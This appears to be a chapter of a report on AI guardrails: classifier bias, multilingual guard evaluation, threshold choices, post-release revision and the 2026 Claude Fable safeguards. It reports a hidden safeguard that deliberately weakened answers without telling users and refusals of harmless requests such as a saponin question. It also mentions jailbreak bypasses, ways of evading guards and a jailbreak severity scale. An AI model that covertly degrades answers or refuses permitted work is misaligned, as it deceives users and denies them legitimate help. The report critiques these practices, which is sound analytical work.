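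The same paper's figures mostly don't support its conclusion that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. Only Airavata, an Indian model, clearly fits that conclusion. It gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 2.6% to 5.7% for the other groups. DeepSeek-R1 7B, by contrast, gave harmful answers to 0.05% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities and 0.59% of those about Jewish people.

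These small differences are also unreliable. One AI judge rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to hostile prompts as harmful, and another rated 1.12%. That gap is larger than any difference between groups for that model. The two judges agreed much more closely about refusals, so the evidence of over-blocking is stronger.

### Reclaimed words

Some people use slurs about themselves or their friends with pride or affection, a practice linguists call reclamation. The same sentence can be harmless or abusive depending on who wrote it. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues took 109 posts by non-binary Twitter users and made variants of each with different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged the variants, first imagining that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, then that they did not. The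 annotators considered 15.5% harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

A classifier that reads only the words must give both authors the same score. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied which author Perspective's scores fit better. They asked members of the targeted groups whether a moderation system should report each of 300 posts containing one of three slurs, then compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score.

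For the n-word, the average gap between the two was 0.42 when the annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined someone else. Perspective in effect scored the word as if an outsider had written it, which would lead it to over-block Black users. For the b-word, which is now common in everyday speech, the gap was slightly smaller for insiders. Only six to nine people judged each word, and the researchers recruited them through networks for AI researchers, so other members of these groups might well answer differently.

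### Requests in other languages

The language of a request can also affect who gets blocked. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next step. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, leaving the agent's actions unchanged. As controls, they reworded the requests in English and made trivial changes to spacing.

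When requests were in Amharic, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrongly flagged about 43 more of the 868 safe steps in the test, an increase of 5.0 percentage points in its false positive rate. A smaller Nemotron model missed 26 more of the 352 attacks (7.4%). A test in English would not have revealed that Amharic speakers would get more wrongful blocks from the first model and less protection from the second.

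Rewording the requests in English changed the verdicts less than translation did, so the language itself seems to matter. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no significant change in any language the researchers tested them in. But Gemini gave the same verdicts even when the researchers removed the request entirely, so its consistency might be a weakness when an action is safe only if the user asked for it.

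The test used only 58 different requests, and a few long ones caused most of the changes. When one request was translated into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of steps, up from 12%. The average for another set of requests could be quite different.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models could apply written policies in ten African languages. They started with questions from experts in six African countries, used GPT-5 to turn these into policies, and generated conversations that followed or broke the policies. The table shows the F1 scores of three guard models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

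| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model works much better with the policy left in English, while DynaGuard works better with a translated policy. The best choice differs even between guard models that read policies, so developers need to test both versions.

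When everything was in the African language, models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili but 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is particularly uncertain because the test had only 39 conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues also used machine translation, so some of the drop may reflect awkward or inaccurate text. The F1 scores don't show how much of the drop comes from wrongful blocks and how much from missed violations.

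### Better data and community-written rules

The most direct remedy is to add examples that the training data lacks, such as attacks on disabled people or harmless sentences that contain the word "gay". This is a good way to correct an association that the classifier should never have learned, but it can't solve the problem of reclaimed words, because two identical texts may need different labels.

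Specialised safety training can also make a guard worse in languages the training doesn't cover. In the tests entirely in African languages, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 52.0, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 64.6. The smaller version scored slightly higher than its base model, so the training doesn't always have this effect. But developers should check that new data for one group hasn't increased errors for another.

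Developers can also ask the affected communities to write the rules, since their members are more likely to recognise a reclaimed word or a local insult. Abdullahi and colleagues argue that regions should have some sovereignty over what counts as acceptable, and Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting affected groups about how training data represents them. However, a community can be consulted without getting to decide the rules. In the African benchmark, for example, experts wrote the original questions but GPT-5 wrote the rules.

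The main objection is that members of a community disagree with each other. Chance and colleagues measured agreement among members of the same group on a scale similar to kappa. When the annotators imagined an insider as the author, their agreement on whether a system should report the post was only 0.17 to 0.20. Religious leaders and gay people in the same country might also want very different rules, so giving the community control could mean giving it to the more powerful group.

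Some of this disagreement may come from how the question was asked rather than the community. Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a detailed definition of harm, and agreement about insiders' posts reached a kappa of 0.80. They used different posts and fewer judgements per post, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a clear definition may help a community agree on a rule even if its members feel differently about the word.

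### Separate thresholds

If a detector scores harmless sentences about one group too high, a developer can raise the threshold for that group. Doing so can hold all sentences to the same standard. Suppose a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 40% chance of harm in most sentences but only 10% in those that mention being gay. A single threshold of 0.5 would then block sentences that mention being gay at a much lower probability of harm, whereas the cost rule requires the same probability in both cases. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a system that detects reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian, using a separate decision boundary for each language.

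Separate thresholds also create problems. An attacker can add an identity word or switch languages to get the higher threshold. When a message mentions several groups, it may be unclear which threshold applies. A system that applies different thresholds to different speakers has to know or guess sensitive facts about them.

Changing the threshold doesn't make a detector better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. Suppose a detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages in both English and Swahili, but catches 90% of harmful messages in English and only 60% in Swahili. Lowering the Swahili threshold might let it catch 90% there too, but it would also block more harmless Swahili messages. Without a better Swahili detector, the developer could make both error rates equal across the two languages only by deliberately making the English detector worse.

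Even equal error rates would not make the flags equally reliable. Suppose a guard has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% for two groups. If 5% of messages about the first group are harmful, 81% of the guard's flags on those messages are correct. If only 1% of messages about the second group are harmful, 45% of its flags on them are correct. This percentage, the guard's precision, depends on the share of messages that are harmful. When that share differs between groups, a guard can't have the same recall, false positive rate and precision for both unless it produces no false positives or catches no harmful messages.

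A developer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. For an automatic block, the false positive rate seems the best choice, because it is the chance that a harmless message will be blocked. Precision matters more when a flag could lead to a ban than when it blocks a single message, because precision is the chance that the flag is correct. For the targets of abuse, the false negative rate is what matters.

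### Context about the speaker

Information about the speaker could help with reclaimed words, where better data and separate thresholds help least. Dorn and colleagues tried this with three older language models. Telling Llama 2 that the author belonged to the targeted group made almost no difference. When they also gave it four worked examples with explanations, its precision rose from 19% to 40%. Combined with the other published figures, this implies that its false positive rate fell from about 70% to about 21%. GPT-3.5 also improved, but Mistral did not.

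Some posts show who is speaking, as when a writer says "some of us". The models did poorly even on these, with a best F1 of 0.24, so a developer shouldn't assume that a guard will use the context it receives.

Newer models may use such context much better, but a chatbot usually has no reliable way to get it. If users could avoid a block by saying they belonged to a group, harassers could say so too. Checking the claim would require evidence of someone's ethnicity, religion or sexuality, and a leak could endanger some users. For most products, it is safer to use what the conversation already reveals and let users contest a block without proving who they are.

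## Monitoring and revising the guardrail after release

Complaints from wrongly blocked users are among the few direct signs that a released guardrail is making mistakes. Because they reveal only wrongful blocking, a developer who relies on them alone will tend to loosen the guardrail without learning which harmful content it fails to block.

### The revision cycle

A developer can organise revisions as a repeating cycle.

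1. Sample live traffic, including messages the guardrail let through, and have reviewers judge each one against the written policy.
2. Collect reports of wrongful blocks from users and reports of bypasses from security researchers.
3. Find the cause of each group of errors.
4. Change the policy, the training data or the threshold, depending on the cause.
5. Rerun the tests from before release, including those the old version passed.
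6. Release the new version, perhaps to a small share of users first, and compare it with the old one on the same traffic.

Developers who don't find out why a guardrail made a mistake can easily make the wrong change. Suppose a guardrail blocks a pharmacist who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. If the written policy prohibits the question, the classifier worked as intended and only changing the policy will help. If the policy allows the question but the classifier gave it a very high score, the training data probably lacks similar questions. If the score was just above the threshold, and many other harmless questions scored there too, the threshold may be too low. Raising the threshold to make up for missing training data would let through more harmful messages on every other subject.

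The fault can also lie outside the classifier. In a Fable conversation, for instance, one flagged message can trigger a fallback again on later turns, so a user may report five wrongful blocks with the same cause.

### Why missed harms are harder to count

Reviewers can count false alarms by reading the flagged messages, but a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would probably contain none of the 50 misses in the earlier example of a million messages.

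Reading the messages that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 2,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores. A small team could read all 2,000. The other 10 misses are spread over about 997,000 messages, and reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of those to expect to find one. The detector's scores are furthest off for these 10 misses, so the developer has the most to learn from them. The developer needs ways to find them that don't depend on the detector's score, such as a second detector, investigations of suspicious accounts or reports from outsiders.

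People who get harmful help from a model have no reason to report it. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible jailbreaks of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Such reports show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to break them.

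### Why fewer flags can mean a worse guardrail

Developers often report that a revision reduced the number of flags. The table compares a hypothetical guardrail with two possible replacements on the same traffic.

| | Old version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 900 | 50 | 135 |
| Total flags | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

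Both replacements cut flags by 85%. Version A removes 94% of the false alarms and still catches every harmful message that the old version caught. Version B flags fewer messages of every kind, so it misses 85 harmful messages that the old version caught, and nine out of ten of its flags are still wrong.

A developer can tell the two replacements apart without searching all the unflagged traffic, because any harmful message that only the new version misses must be among those the old version flagged and the new one doesn't. If neither replacement flags anything new, there are 850 such messages. If reviewers read a random sample of 300, they would expect to find about 30 harmful messages with version B. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the 850, or roughly eight messages, are harmful.

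This check covers only requests that people made while the old version was running. Someone who knew the guardrail would block a question may have stopped asking it, and may start again once the rules loosen. The developer therefore needs to sample requests again some weeks after releasing the new version.

The number of flags can also fall because frustrated users leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. Suppose security researchers account for 5% of a product's sessions and 80% of its flags. If half of them leave, flags per session fall by about 38%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

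### Claude Fable from June to September 2026

Anthropic revised Fable's guardrails three times in the model's first three months. The company produced all the results in the table itself.

| Date | Change | Published result | Missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions | How many of those sessions involved anything harmful |
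| July 1 | Return with a new cybersecurity classifier | Reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases | How many more harmless coding requests it flagged |
| August 7 | Rewritten biology policy | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Whether it missed more harmful requests |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with a looser cybersecurity rule | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity | Whether misses rose in live use |

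The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, three days after the model became available and after the Amazon researchers reported a bypass. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The suspension interrupted the revision cycle because Anthropic had no new public traffic to sample, and it made its first revision in response to one report.

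### The July classifier

The 99% figure for the new classifier covers only the technique in that report, not the variations a determined attacker would try next. Anthropic says that in the small fraction of cases that still get through, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this verdict to Anthropic. Because both versions received the same verdict, it is little evidence of how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

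Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it had got worse, restricting coding more and blocking basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's warning about the new classifier. The biology complaints are harder to explain, because the company had blocked almost all biology from the start and announced no change to that rule in July. Many users had the model for only three days in June, so they may have been running into the original rule for the first time.

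Some users thought that Anthropic had weakened the model itself. paddo writes that BridgeBench, an outside tester, reran its benchmark and showed that the model was unchanged but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. User reports are useful for finding problems like this, but the users' explanations may be wrong.

### The two meanings of 85%

In Anthropic's own tests, the August rewrite of the biology policy cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company expected users to notice the change mainly in everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and said health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, so the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

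Anthropic also verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives no trigger rate for either the old classifier or the new one, so "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 90%. A request that the old classifier caught but the new one misses could also do more harm than before, because Fable now answers it instead of the weaker Opus.

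In September, Anthropic said instead that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure was for all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the change, 200 of them for dual-use research that the classifier should still catch. Cutting the other 800 by 85% would leave 120, for a total of 320, a fall of only 68%. For the total to fall by 85%, the new classifier would also have to let through 170 of the 200 dual-use requests.

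The most likely explanation is that dual-use requests were a very small share of the original fallbacks, since far more people ask about their symptoms than about virology. But people outside Anthropic can't rule out a rise in misses unless the company publishes that share or the results of reviewing the requests it newly allowed.

### Fable 5.1 and the looser cybersecurity rule

Part of the 60% fall in false positives came from the new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still trigger a fallback.

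A rule change also makes it harder to compare false positives before and after, because requests that the old rule prohibited may count as harmless under the new one. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100 requests, 40 of them correctly under the old rule but wrongly under the new one, and 60 wrongly under both. The new classifier blocks 40, all wrongly under the new rule. False positives fell by 60%, from 100 to 40, if both classifiers are judged by the new rule, but by a third, from 60 to 40, if each is judged by the rule in force at the time. A developer should say which comparison it used.

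The size of the reduction also depends on the traffic. paddo cites two of Anthropic's tests of attacks on AI agents. In one, the share of runs that fell back to another model dropped from 60% with Fable 5 to 23% with Fable 5.1. In the other, which used coding tasks, the share of requests that fell back only dropped from 99% to 95%. These were deliberate attacks, so Anthropic partly intended a high fallback rate, but the second result shows that the reduction for one kind of work can be much smaller than the average.

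Most of the evidence about what the guardrail misses comes from red-teaming. Anthropic's system card for the model reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on Anthropic's scale, but less severe ones may exist. According to paddo, outside testers at Trajectory Labs got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours and 6,500 requests, but they got four when they also used a second, weaker model. These tests don't show how many harmful requests from ordinary accounts now get through.

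### Fable 5.2 and trusted access

By November, Anthropic was relying more on verifying users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, released on November 9, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that need more than these safeguards allow can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through two recently expanded verification programmes.

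Checking who users are helps where retraining can't, because a virologist and an attacker may send the same request. These checks could also lower Fable's flag rate by moving professionals to Mythos, so the developer has to count users of both when it compares versions.

### Revisions by other developers

Few developers have published a history as detailed as Fable's, but some have reported both missed harmful requests and blocked benign ones, which is more useful. The closest comparison is SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards, in which Astra refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but also blocked more benign ones. The model changed along with the safeguards, as it did with Fable 5.1, but readers can still see both the benefit to OpenAI and the drawback for its users.

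Zhang and Ren reported recall and the false positive rate for IBM's self-harm detector before and after retraining. Both improved, though the training and test logs may have overlapped. By contrast, Jigsaw did not number its versions of Perspective, so researchers could easily compare scores from two versions without realising it.

Developers also tighten their guardrails. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI moved in opposite directions on September 1. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, while OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its framework and narrowed access to it. Both decisions concerned the ability to find vulnerabilities. The companies' flag rates alone could not show whether Astra was more dangerous than Fable 5.1 or the companies weighed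 the same risk differently.

### How fast to fix a bypass

A reported bypass may need a fix before the next scheduled revision. Anthropic drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly to decide how quickly to respond to each one. The table describes low and high scores for each of the scale's four questions.

| Question | Low score | High score |
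|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

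Capability gain depends on what the answers add to an attacker's hacking skills. It is lower if only some of the answers work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which ones. Ease of use depends on how much skill with language models the technique requires.

Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", so adding scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. This suits bypasses, because one that is both powerful and easy to find is much more dangerous than one that is only powerful. If each point made a bypass three times as dangerous, two more points in total would make it nine times as dangerous.

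This works only if a point means the same on every question, which is doubtful. A well-known technique that gives attackers slightly better help with many tasks could outscore a secret one that finds a serious new flaw in widely used software. The draft lets reviewers raise the secret technique's level and lists this kind of finding as a reason to do so. They can't lower the well-known technique's level, so they may treat it as more urgent than it is.

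For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. As a preliminary measure, a developer could lower the classifier's threshold for the affected topic within hours. The lower threshold would block more harmless requests, so the developer should replace it after retraining the classifier.

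Scores can change while the developer is working on a fix. Discoverability jumps if someone publishes the technique, and capability gain falls when other models gain the same capability, as in the Log4Shell example. The developer therefore needs to recheck bypasses with low scores, even if they don't need an immediate fix.

Anthropic also hopes that a shared scale will help governments decide when to act. The Amazon finding would probably have scored at or near 0, yet it led to Fable being off the market for almost three weeks. But Anthropic proposed the scale after that dispute and has an interest in a scale that rates the finding as minor. A government might reasonably want to do its own scoring, especially on capability gain, because that score depends on the other models the reviewers test.

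### Keeping traffic for 30 days

A developer can only review past traffic that it has kept. From June 9, Anthropic required every business using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to allow prompts and answers to be retained for 30 days, either by Anthropic or by the cloud company providing the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that classifiers can detect some attacks, such as espionage campaigns, only by analysing many requests together. The company also uses the data to find false positives. It could also run an old classifier and a new one on the same stored messages, as in the comparison of versions A and B.

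The rule affected only businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer apps. By default, its staff cannot read the retained business data, but a small group of approved reviewers can see it in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. An attacker could therefore spread requests over several months, and the monitoring would connect the early requests with the later ones only if it had flagged the early ones at the time.

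Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes why some businesses found the rule hard to accept. A company that lets a new firm hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update contracts. Other rules may limit who can see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or non-public information. A business using Microsoft's cloud with zero retention also had technical work to do, because it needed a separate subscription for the new models.

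Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and concludes that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now adjacent concepts. The match is weak evidence that officials would see customers' prompts, since the order concerns access to models. However, Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, so a cautious customer might ask what those reports contain.

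In September, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. A business can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details, and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider to store and move it. The system entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

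Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, and therefore without the monitoring that the company had called necessary in June. Anthropic may have judged that banks and other large businesses posed little risk, but it had also warned that attackers steal such customers' login details.

Under the new system, when fully automated review is on, the customer's own staff decide whether a flag was correct. They are well placed to recognise a stolen account or an authorised security test. But unless they share their conclusions, Anthropic won't know which flags were mistakes and will have fewer real examples for correcting the next classifier.

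## Notice, appeal and responsibility

A bank that reviews its own flags has staff who can recognise a mistake and correct it. Most people who run into a guardrail have only the message on their screen. They can fairly ask for five things:

1. to know that a guardrail stepped in
2. a reason they can understand
3. a way to contest the decision
4. a person who looks at the contested case
5. the name of whoever answers for the outcome

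A developer should provide more of this when the user has lost more. If a question about a blood test goes to a weaker model, a notice that names the subject is probably enough. Someone who loses an account they depend on for work should get all five.

Anthropic offers more recourse for a banned account than for a blocked request. Fable users see a notice when a request falls back to another model, and can press "Send feedback" if they think the block was a mistake. Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its safeguards but doesn't promise to answer them. If it bans an account, the owner can submit an appeal form and staff can investigate, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. This leaves out people whose losses fall between a single block and a ban. For example, a toxicologist whose requests fall back every day may lose almost as much as a banned user, but has only the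 feedback button.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can change something. Amer and colleagues argue that the people accountable for a guardrail need the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes, revise the policy or suspend the system, and they don't count a token approval step as oversight.

### What notice and review cost

Developers have three main reasons for offering less. The first is that explanations help attackers. A student who is notified that biology triggered a block learns what to rephrase, but an attacker learns from the same notice that a disguise failed. An exact score would help attackers more, because they could see whether each new wording was getting closer to passing. This is a strong argument for keeping scores private but a weak one for hiding the block itself, since anyone who gets a refusal already knows that something stopped the answer.

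Human review is also expensive, though reviewing only appeals costs far less than reviewing every block. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day and blocks 0.05% of them. At five minutes each, checking all 500,000 blocks would take about 5,200 full-time reviewers. If users appealed 1% of the blocks, 52 reviewers could handle the appeals. Attackers could flood the system with false appeals, but a developer can limit how many each account may file.

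The third objection is privacy, because a reviewer may read about someone's illness or a company's trade secrets. A user who appeals can consent to the review, which removes most of the problem. The problem remains when a company reads conversations that nobody asked it to review, as it does before reporting someone to the police. Review also requires a stored conversation, so a business that doesn't let the developer keep any data may have to submit the message again.

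### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards operated without notifying users. It was designed to weaken answers to requests it classified as concerning frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The company disclosed this in a 319-page system card, which described the measure as "not visible to the user". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

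The safeguard could affect a few customers much more than that average. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. They probably sent much more than average, which would lower the percentage, but the effect on an AI laboratory could still be large.

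Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up developers who were willing to break its terms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for choosing a hidden measure. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

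Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried about the effect on academic research.

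Anthropic backed down the next day. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Giving users notice therefore probably did reduce accuracy somewhat.

Notice was still justified despite that drawback. A researcher who sees a block can switch to another model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer about why a training run keeps failing might abandon a good idea. Users also couldn't report weakened answers they didn't know about, so they couldn't check Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives. The secrecy also gave people outside the 0.03% a reason to suspect that ordinary bad answers were deliberate.

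Making the safeguard visible doesn't settle whether it should exist. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its rivals, so it is badly placed to be the only judge of this safeguard.

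### Paying for a blocked request

Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any output if the block concerns biology, frontier AI development or distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a classifier in any category stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the request and the text produced so far. An Opus answer after a fallback costs extra, although Anthropic gives a credit for processing the conversation again.

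The charge for a refused request can be tiny. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which two researchers asked how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the refusal cost two cents. DeepSeek's open model gave a complete answer for four cents, or five at a higher setting. One of the researchers, an expert in the method, scored DeepSeek's five-cent answer at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The test covered only one question, but in this case the block probably protected nobody.

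Anthropic intends the charges to disrupt coordinated attacks, but at two cents each, the roughly 100,000 attempts in Fable's outside bounty programme would have cost only $2,000. That might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Refunding the charge when a reviewer overturns a block would preserve whatever deterrence there is without charging users for the developer's mistakes.

### Who gets trusted access

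Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the three current tiers of trusted access for security professionals. The table shows what each tier requires.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must provide | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals on paid plans, and organisations | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie, or business registration details | Two days |
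| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking systems, for up to 75 users | Business details, proof of testing work, background checks on staff | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users | The same, plus tighter control of devices and a review involving the US government | None |

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Applicants who are rejected can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

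OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, requires more from individuals: a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. It excludes people under 18 and people in some regions. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a rejection or explain the checks behind it. In a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that the system kept rejecting their application even though the identity check had succeeded. Support replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals. A teammate had passed after several attempts on different devices.

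OpenAI now lets some applicants try again. It has also admitted that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual accounts. The company apologised, but the affected users had to reapply with no guarantee of getting their access back. An appeal to someone with authority to examine how the result was reached would be most useful in this situation.

Other people, such as independent penetration testers who want Red Team Access, can't meet the conditions however well the process works. In an earlier version of its rules, from October 2026, Anthropic said it might also exclude organisations because of their legal environment or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Excluding organisations for their legal environment could shut out an honest company because of the country it works in.

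Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* admits only organisations. Anthropic is working with the US government to set up a programme for life scientists, but has enrolled only the first participants.

Governments sometimes decide who gets access to a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default. A customer rejected by officials gains little by appealing to the developer, which may not know why they were rejected.

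Applicants to both developers also have to trust a third company, the identity-checking firm Persona, with their documents. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that it uses them only to confirm identity, not to train models. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the help page gives no specific retention period. A breach at Persona could expose security researchers who use either service.

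The strongest complaint about these programmes is that criminals don't apply to them. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product but stopped before the fix was finished. Rather than hand over a passport and give up data-retention exemptions, the engineer used an open model, GLM 5.3, to confirm and repair the flaw. OpenAI itself doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse. But the complaint is much weaker for attacks that open models can't carry out.

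### Account bans and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A developer may ban a user without knowing whether the person meant any harm. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found about 35 potentially concerning biology research efforts in 30 days of activity. It blocked multiple accounts and described five cases in detail. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the people in those cases were working scientists and that the company could not be certain of their intentions. They had also evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, which gave the company a clearer reason to act. A scientist banned without such a breach should at least be able to show a reviewer evidence of legitimate work.

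The killings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raised the question of whether banning a user is enough. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town, including five pupils at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered referring it to the police. They decided against it because they found no "credible and imminent planning".

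TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) confirms that staff discussed contacting the authorities. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that safety staff recommended a referral and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the suit bases these allegations on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. No court has yet tested them.

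OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts. A conversation no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today. As in the Raine case, the detector had found the danger, and the dispute is about how OpenAI responded.

The main argument against frequent referrals is the number of innocent people they would affect. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, notes the company's concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is planning an attack. A classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else would flag 640 attackers and about 80,000 other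 people, and reporting all of them would be indefensible.

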